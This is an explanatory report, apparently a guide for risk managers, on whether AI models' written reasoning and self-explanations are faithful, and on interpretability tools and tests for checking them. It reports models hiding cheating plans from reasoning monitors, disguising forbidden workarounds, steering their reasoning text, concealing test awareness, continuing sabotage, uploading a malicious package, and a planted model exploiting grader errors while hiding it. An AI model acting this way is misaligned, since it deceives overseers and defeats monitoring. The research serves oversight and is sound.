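Another test alters the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the missing or damaged steps probably weren't needed to reach it. How often the answer changed varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on what they had written. A changed answer shows that the text influenced it, but the text may still omit other influences. The tester must also be able to edit the reasoning, which providers of hosted reasoning models seldom allow.

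A deployer can always check whether a stated reason, including one given in a summary or a later explanation, predicts what the model does in new cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led readers to wrong predictions, and that more convincing explanations were no better. Newer models do better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tested 18 of them and found that reading a model's explanation removed 11 to 37 percent of the errors an observer otherwise made in predicting its answers to related questions. However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were seriously misleading.

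### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its written reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what the model did. It is a looser standard than faithfulness, because the reasoning can omit many influences and still reveal the one that matters.

OpenAI measures this by having a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and answer a question about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a planted change affected the answer or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If the two are multiplied, for example, a monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

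Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. In two tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In one of these, which used health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Yet Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than Sol's did. In a coding test, Astra's reasoning tended to present a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol's more openly described bypassing the rule.

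None of these tests included an instruction to hide anything. OpenAI also ran tests in which Astra was explicitly told to evade monitoring, and its launch announcement bases the finding on those, but the decline also appears without that instruction.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an added instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra had to name the official who had been known as the "masked man on the white horse", but was instructed to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning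 models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated the lack of this ability as a safeguard.

AISI measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. The problems were graded by how long they take a person, and the length at which a model succeeds half the time was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. It also found Astra's written reasoning more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases, though people could generally still follow it.

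### What Anthropic has reported about Claude

Several of Anthropic's measurements also show gaps between a model's written reasoning and what it did, but they are different measurements, so they can't be used to rank Claude against Astra. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview took over a task in which someone had already begun to undermine research. It seldom continued the sabotage, but when it did, its reasoning failed to match its actions 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes training cases in which the model worked out how an evaluator would score it, and in at least one case concealed something, without showing this in its written reasoning.

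Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model does not always say when it is aware of being tested or graded. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places that model among those most able to control their reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the most relevant figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, which comes from readings of the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, these readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The figure includes cases where the model also wrote the recognition down, so it does not measure how much the reasoning left out. The paper criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.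 Anyone who relies on the model's written reasoning has the same problem, since an influence this common may not appear in the text.

### Why hard tasks still leave a trail

The main argument for reading the reasoning anyway is that a transformer has to write down some of its steps when a task has more dependent steps than its layers can hold. The number of layers is fixed, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token the model has written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several laboratories, made this case but warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way was fragile.

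Experiments support the argument. In 2025, METR repeated the hint test with clues that the models could use only by working through them, and the models' written reasoning almost always showed that they had used the clues. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

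That limit excludes much of what a risk manager needs to explain. A capable model can sort an insurance claim or screen a loan application with very little work. If Astra can solve half-hour mathematics problems without writing anything, it doesn't need to write out its reasoning to refer a bicycle claim. The argument from necessity is therefore much more useful for investigating a long, complicated agent run than a routine decision.

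Training can also teach a model to leave its reasons out of the text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. Developers have since tried to avoid grading the reasoning, but have sometimes exposed it to grading by accident. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports Anthropic's admission that the code that assigned rewards had access to the written reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not know how large the effect was.

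Avoiding direct pressure on a model's reasoning during training may not be enough to keep that reasoning monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's control over its reasoning text grew during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to solve problems without writing. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. Until it is known, a deployer should treat monitorability as a property of one model version and check it again after every update.

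### Whether models can report on themselves

Asking a model to explain an output after the fact would be more useful if models had reliable access to their own workings. Anthropic's researchers found a clear failure in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had learned how people explain addition from human writing, separately from learning its own way to add.

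Other experiments have found that models have a limited ability to introspect. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Meta's Llama 70B predicted 48.5 percent of its answers correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, predicted only 31.8 percent of Llama's answers. Llama therefore seems to have used information about itself that the record did not contain. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the pattern for a chosen concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best models tested, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials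 under the best settings.

Training can improve a model's reports about its own reasoning. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly assigned weights for features of each option. The models could then state those weights with moderate accuracy, although nobody had told them the weights. Training them to report the weights made their reports more accurate, including for choices they had not practised reporting on. The reported weights are close to a feature attribution in words, and the researchers could check them against the weights they had assigned.

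OpenAI has trained models to produce a narrower kind of report, which it calls a confession. After answering, the model writes a separate statement of whether it followed its instructions. The training rewards this statement only for honesty, and its content does not affect the reward for the answer. In tests on a version of GPT-5 Thinking in late 2025, the model broke its instructions and failed to report it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. The method works best for violations that the model can recognise. If a bias shaped the answer in a way the model cannot detect, the model cannot report it.

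These results depend on knowing the right answer during training. Nobody knows the true cause of most real decisions, and a developer who rewards explanations that people like will get more convincing explanations, whether or not they are accurate.

### What a risk manager can infer

A stated reason is a good lead. It can point to something that nobody would have thought to test, and testing it is usually cheap. Suppose the summary for the bicycle claim gives the reason that the receipt was dated two days before the theft. The insurer can change one fact at a time and rerun the claim, with invented results as follows:

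| Version of the claim | Referred to the fraud team |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 |
| Receipt dated two years before the theft | 88 of 100 |
| Claimant's earlier claim removed | 35 of 100 |

The stated reason barely matters, but an earlier claim that the summary never mentioned matters a great deal. If the insurer had given the claimant the stated reason, the explanation would have been false, and in the EU it could also have breached the GDPR. The same caution applies to the reasons a model gives for rejecting a job applicant.

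If the referral rate had dropped sharply when the receipt date changed, the model's stated reason would have become evidence, though mainly because of the reruns. That evidence would have been stronger if the insurer had used the same reason to predict the results for several other claims and the predictions had been correct.

Sometimes the reasoning text is useful evidence even before anyone reruns the model. If the raw reasoning sets out a plan to use a forbidden data field, that is a strong sign that something went wrong, even if the model never carried out the plan, and it justifies stopping the system while someone checks. A summary containing such a plan justifies the same response. The absence of a plan does not show that the model avoided the field, particularly if the task is easy or the model's reasoning is short.

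A model's account of its reasoning needs the most care when it would excuse the model's behavior. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and then uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Investigators can record that the model wrote this, but they would have to test whether the belief caused the upload, for instance by rerunning the task in an isolated copy of the environment with the signs of a simulation removed.

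## Reading the model's internal activity

A language model's written reasoning can omit things that shaped its answer, but anything in the prompt that affects the answer must pass through the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Someone who can record the activations can search them for influences that the text omits. Providers can do this with their own models, and deployers can do it with open-weight models they run on their own machines, but customers of a hosted model can't.

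The investigator usually starts after the event, when the original activations are gone. Running the saved prompt and answer through the same weights reproduces them almost exactly. This involves no random sampling, because the text is already fixed.

Researchers mainly use six methods:

| Method | What it produces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The probability that one chosen property is present | Labelled examples, then almost nothing per run |
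| Sparse autoencoder | A short list of active "features", which someone has to label | Expensive training for each layer, then little per run; free ones exist for some open-weight models |
| Attribution graph | A diagram of the features that contributed to one output | A set of trained features, plus expert time for each prompt |
| Jacobian lens | A list of words linked to an activation | One large calculation per layer, then little per run |
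| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about an activation | Further training of a language model, then one generated answer per question |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs describing an activation | Training two language models together, then about 500 generated tokens per activation |

### Detecting one property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Suppose the insurer with the stolen-bicycle claim now runs an open-weight model, and wants to know whether the model registers that a claimant has claimed before. An analyst would take these steps:

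1. Collect several hundred claims, about half of them from people with an earlier claim.
2. Run each one through the model and save the activations h at one layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression, as in a simple credit score, that predicts from h whether there was an earlier claim.
4. Test it on claims that played no part in the fitting.

Once trained, the probe takes little enough compute to run on every claim. However, a probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and it may instead detect something correlated with it. If people with earlier claims write longer letters, a probe meant to detect earlier claims may be measuring length. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as a general weakness of probes, which detect correlations and may find properties the model doesn't use.

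### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. Single numbers in an activation tend to play a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one is seldom informative. The autoencoder converts the activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training typically minimises

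‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and the second term penalises the use of many entries at once. The hope is that each entry, called a feature, then stands for one recognisable concept. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and usually have a language model summarise what they have in common. The label is therefore a guess about the feature, and it can be wrong even when the feature itself is useful.

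### Testing whether the information caused the output

Probes and features show that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it. In the insurer's reruns, the earlier claim mattered and the receipt date barely did, but a probe might detect both equally well. To find out which one matters, the investigator has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Steering does this by adding a chosen pattern v to an activation h, giving h + αv. The value of α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the pattern. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used steering to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to mean harm. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. Suppressing a single feature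 associated with refusal raised it to 93 percent, which is good evidence that the feature helped cause the wrong answers.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the insurer's model refers the bicycle claim with a probability of 0.90, and the same claim with "one earlier claim" changed to "no earlier claim" with a probability of 0.35. The analyst reruns the original, but at layer 20 overwrites the activations for that phrase with those from the changed version. If the probability drops to 0.42, the patch has removed

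(0.90 − 0.42) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 87 percent

of the difference, so most of the earlier claim's effect passes through those activations. All these figures are invented. Patching locates an influence without identifying what the activations represent, so analysts often combine it with labelled features.

Both tests need controls, because a large enough change to a model's internal activity in any direction will change its output. The investigator should compare the result with that of a random pattern of the same size. If the output doesn't change, that is weak evidence that the information was irrelevant, since the model may have used it at another layer or carried it in several places.

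### Tracing one output with an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of these methods because they are meant to show how a prompt led to a particular output. Researchers replace part of the network with sparse features that imitate it, run the prompt, and use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the chosen token. They then remove the weak links, group related features, and test the resulting account by steering. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from how it describes doing so.

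*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph captured only part of what the model did. At that time, an expert could take several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. An organisation that owes every refused applicant an explanation cannot depend on a method like this.

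Some of the gaps have since narrowed. The 2025 graphs took the model's attention as given, so they could show that the model drew on an earlier word but not why. Goel and colleagues explained one such case. In the questions they studied, features that detect harm combined with the refusal feature to turn the model's attention away from the correct answer. Researchers also have quicker ways to decide what to trace, including the lens and the autoencoders described next. Neither advance provides a new success rate to compare with the old one.

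### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper on what it calls the J-space, a subset of the patterns in Claude's internal computations. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that the paper draws an analogy between these patterns and a prominent model of conscious thought. Many people took Anthropic's paper to claim that Claude is conscious as humans are, but the paper doesn't go that far. For someone investigating an output, the useful part is the accompanying tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

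A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number later in the network would change if a number at the current layer changed slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in text gives each layer one fixed conversion from an activation to a list of words. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" at a middle layer, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

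Some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the simple average, which makes it less reliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and learns how to weight them. In practice, the weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present this as an early result, but have released the code and ready-made lenses, so a deployer can try the method on an open-weight model.

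A list of words can't express much. If the lens shows "test", "hide" and "grader", the reader still has to guess how they are related.

### Turning an activation into sentences

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on examples where they know the answer, usually because the original prompt contained it. They then insert a new activation into the oracle's prompt, where a word would normally go, and ask their question.

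Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that slightly rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's test score by 10 percent. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a refusal to help bypass an electronic lock, one produced a story about memorable brand names. A question also suggests an answer, so an oracle can respond plausibly without using the activation.

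Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), asks no question. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training goes as follows:

1. Run ordinary text through the original model and collect activations from one layer.
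2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be tracking at the point where each snippet stops. Train both copies on these summaries, because without this start the verbalizer produces nonsense.
3. Let the verbalizer describe new activations and the reconstructor rebuild them.
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjust the reconstructor to reduce that error further.

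The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. This fraction is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, so the final descriptions still miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

This reward does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer also began by imitating Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and the researchers accept that this introduces biases they have not measured.

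The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens, so the researchers describe only a sample. A deployer may be able to skip the training, since the team has released trained NLAs for several open-weight models. These NLAs also seem to work on further-trained versions of a model, though the team did not study this carefully.

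### What the autoencoders found in Claude

NLAs have been most useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model began its answer. This led the team to search for and find faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Because the team could check the training data directly, the finding doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

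Another case shows how the methods work together. Testers had Opus 4.6 solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and had relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the earlier answer contributed more than the tool's result.

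The team also tested some descriptions by steering the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation did not work on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which earlier research had located the right layer.

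In a test closer to a real safety problem, the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd answers than when they steered it with a random pattern. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not name the new answer. The result is still fragile because the team could not readily reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

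#### Unstated awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Developers used to detect this recognition mainly from what the model wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description of the model's internal activity at each token. A language model then checked whether any description referred to a test. The researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 percent.

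Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports how often the descriptions showed signs that the model was aware of being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, they did so 16 percent of the time, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data for training.

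The contrast with real use is the best reason to take the first two figures seriously. However, the model also counted as aware of being tested in 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The paper takes this 4 percent as the background level and reports rates above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model had written nothing about being tested.

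Nobody can check directly what the model represented, so the team also changed conditions that should affect the result. Measured awareness rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards a pattern associated with tests and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests also tended to lower it, although some differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks support using the rates to compare tests, but 26 percent is not an estimate of how often the model took a problem to be a test. A response counts as aware if any of its 50 sampled tokens does, so sampling more tokens could raise the rate but not lower it. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the relevant passage.

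#### The auditing benchmark

The team tested whether NLAs help with a whole investigation, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 errors in the automated graders that developers use in training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then taught the model to exploit many of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor and had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour.

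Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected those habits.

This is a real improvement on a hard task, but the best-equipped auditors still failed at least 85 percent of the time. When auditors could search the documents used to plant the motive, searching alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. An NLA trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive. The team had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, because some valid findings earned no credit under the older rules. This was reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

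#### False statements

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not reduce the rate. One description of the carrot-and-rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anyone can catch this kind of error by reading the prompt, but a false statement about what the model was planning could look just as convincing, and there would be nothing to check it against.

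Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the checkable errors to learn which statements are more reliable. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details. For example, a description of a text about Korean royal records might get the subject right but name a source that the text never mentions. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular statement was true. These patterns come from statements about the prompt, and nobody knows whether they hold equally well for statements about the model's reasoning.

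An investigator should therefore treat a description as a lead to test, much like a model's written reasoning. It has one advantage over asking the model afterwards, because the verbalizer is given a single activation rather than the whole conversation and so has less material for constructing a plausible story.

### A bank's monitor for AI agents

Most of this research comes from companies that build models. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, show what a deployer can do with an open-weight model and public tools. They work at the bank Barclays and want to catch an agent's mistakes before it acts, for example when it answers from memory instead of looking up a price as it should.

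The monitor averages the activations for the last 32 tokens before each step, at several layers, and passes them through published sparse autoencoders. One probe on the resulting features predicts whether the step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk. Looking something up generally counts as low risk, creating a file as medium, and logging in or sending an email as high. In the proposed design, software would then allow the step, send it for review or block it.

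Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on a public dataset of agent tasks, and compared them with simpler probes on the raw activations. The last row below, worked out from their counts, shows how a monitor would do if it rated every action as low risk:

| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a tool, from features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Need for a tool, from raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
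| Risk level, from features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, from raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Risk level, always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The feature-based risk probe looks accurate mainly because low-risk actions are common. For GPT-OSS, it recognised 49 of 69 high-risk actions and rated 17 of the other 20 as low risk. Those figures are more useful than the 90.3 percent accuracy to a bank that wants to stop high-risk actions.

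The other probe seems more useful. When GPT-OSS ran the tasks itself, it skipped a tool in 34.2 percent of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. On the test data, it raised a false alarm on 23 percent of the steps that needed no tool. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but probably not if a person has to review each one.

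The simpler probes were more accurate on this data, but Tatsat and Shater keep the features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. How much this helps depends on the features' labels. In Gemma, the leading features for risk concern passwords and logging in, which makes sense. The leading features for whether a tool is needed include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which would do little to help an auditor work out why the monitor flagged a particular step.

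Tatsat and Shater also deleted features to see which ones affected the probe's output. Removing the top ten changed the output on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS, while removing the top 200 changed it on only 1 of 10 for Gemma. This shows what the monitor relies on but, as they note, not what made the agent act. To show that, they would have to change the activations while the agent is running.

The monitor also needs adjusting to each new setting. Without retraining, the feature-based risk probe agreed with the assigned labels less than half the time on a second public benchmark. In one trading task, it rated all five steps as high risk, including two that only looked up order and account details. Before relying on the probes, a bank would have to label examples of its own tools and test the probes on those examples.

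### Why two laboratories changed course

For years, researchers in this field mainly aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, much as a programmer might reconstruct a finished program's source code. Two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of approach in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but that partial understanding has already proved useful. Their main example of this came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern linked to that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 percent of the time.

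The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was also a factor. It spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress largely by how well they rebuilt activations from few features, which did not measure whether the features were useful. The team had expected probes built on features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. It now judges methods by their results on practical tasks and recommends trying the simplest ones first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. This advice fits Barclays' comparison, in which ordinary probes did better on familiar data and neither kind was consistently better on the second benchmark.

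Anthropic followed a year later, for more urgent reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team worries that written reasoning will become a weaker check on models, since Claude Mythos 5.2, like GPT-6 Astra, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company also needs to find out why its models have caused real incidents, and the answer often depends on what a model represented internally when it acted. The team still does basic research, but it now studies models at several levels of abstraction and no longer makes decomposing them completely its first priority.

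Some researchers think this shift is a mistake. One reply to the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have planned their work around its expected uses. Another researcher answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects more specifically that a verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. NLA descriptions do contain false statements, so this risk is real, though Anthropic partly addresses it by confirming findings by other means.

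There is also new evidence that full understanding may be closer than it seemed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses research by the company Goodfire suggesting that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most people assumed. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, and most neurons seemed to have a single identifiable role. Outsiders can't tell whether this holds for the large laboratories' closed models. Interest extends beyond academia, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

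Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that the older aim will succeed, and they do not want everyone to abandon it. Its strongest attraction for risk management is that it might one day show that something, such as deception, is absent. A probe can detect a known kind of deception, and an NLA's output may happen to mention an unknown kind, but if neither finds any, the model may still be deceiving its users in a way that both miss.

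## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and whether people use it well

An organisation needs to test an explanation method before relying on it. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers on building and running machine learning systems, found that explanation methods are widely used but their reliability is not tested enough.

The five tests below suit almost any method. The pass marks in the table are suggestions, and an organisation should set its own before it sees any results.

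| Test | Measure | Suggested pass mark | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the inputs ranked as important | Change in the output, compared with removing random inputs | A bigger change than random removal in at least 80 percent of cases, with two ways of removing | Outputs |
| Randomise the model | Overlap between the top inputs before and after | Overlap falls to the level of chance | Weights |
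| Repeat on near-identical inputs | How often the main reason changes | At most 5 percent of copies whose output stayed the same | Outputs |
| Predict new outputs | Accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it | A clear gain, and a larger one than an explanation of a different case gives | Outputs |
| Plant a known cause | How often investigators find the cause | Clearly more often than investigators without the method | A model or prompt the tester can alter |

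### Removing the important inputs

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs behind an output, removing them should change the output a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those inputs.

Suppose the insurer's model refers a claim to the fraud team in 90 percent of runs, and an explanation names two facts as the cause. In this invented example, removing both facts lowers the rate to 40 percent, and keeping only those two gives 85 percent. The large drop in the first test (50 points) and the small drop in the second (5 points) support the explanation. But the insurer should also remove random pairs of facts. If that lowers the rate to 45 percent on average, removing the two named facts has only slightly more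 effect than removing an average pair.

For longer texts, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deletes 5 percent of the tokens at a time, over 20 steps, and records how likely the answer is to flip. An insertion test instead adds tokens, starting with the top-ranked ones. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), an attribution method beat random rankings on 91 percent of the tokens it explained under deletion and 78 percent under insertion, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected of a useless method.

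Testing an explanation by removing parts of the input can mislead, because the altered inputs are unlike anything the model met in training. A model may reject a CV with every third word missing because the text is garbled, whatever the missing words were. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of changing the input and the model has also been trained on inputs altered in that way. Few deployed models have had such training.

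The tester can replace words with other realistic text instead of deleting them. In *ICE* (2026), results differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on the method, and in 18 of 56 English set-ups that used plain deletion, the attributions did worse than random ones. Replacement can also mislead, because the new words may carry some of the same information and make a good explanation look weak. An explanation that passes with both methods deserves more confidence than one that passes with only one.

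A supplier may instead point out that its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline, as SHAP's always do. *The Attribution Contract* found only a weak relationship between how closely attributions added up and how well their rankings did in deletion and insertion tests, so checking the sum is a poor substitute for those tests.

### Randomising the model

To test whether an explanation reflects what a model learned, the tester replaces the model's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and runs the same explanation method again. The explanation should change. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), an explanation that stays the same is probably generic and reveals little about the model's logic.

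Some explanation methods fail tests of faithfulness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP, a method for highlighting the important parts of an image, ranked those parts almost the same way after the researchers randomised three layers of the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores for labels of sparse autoencoder features were about as high on random networks as on trained ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that such a label describes anything the model learned.

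The choice of similarity measure can lead to the wrong verdict. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which concerns a medical imaging model, the explanations before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 (1 means the same pattern), which looks like a failure. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, because the two maps were smooth and similar overall but peaked in different places. Comparing the top inputs is usually safer, since people act on those.

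Passing the comparison with a random network shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison but calls it a low bar. Customers of a hosted model can ask the provider for the result, or test the explanation method on a similar open-weight model.

### Repeating the explanation on near-identical inputs

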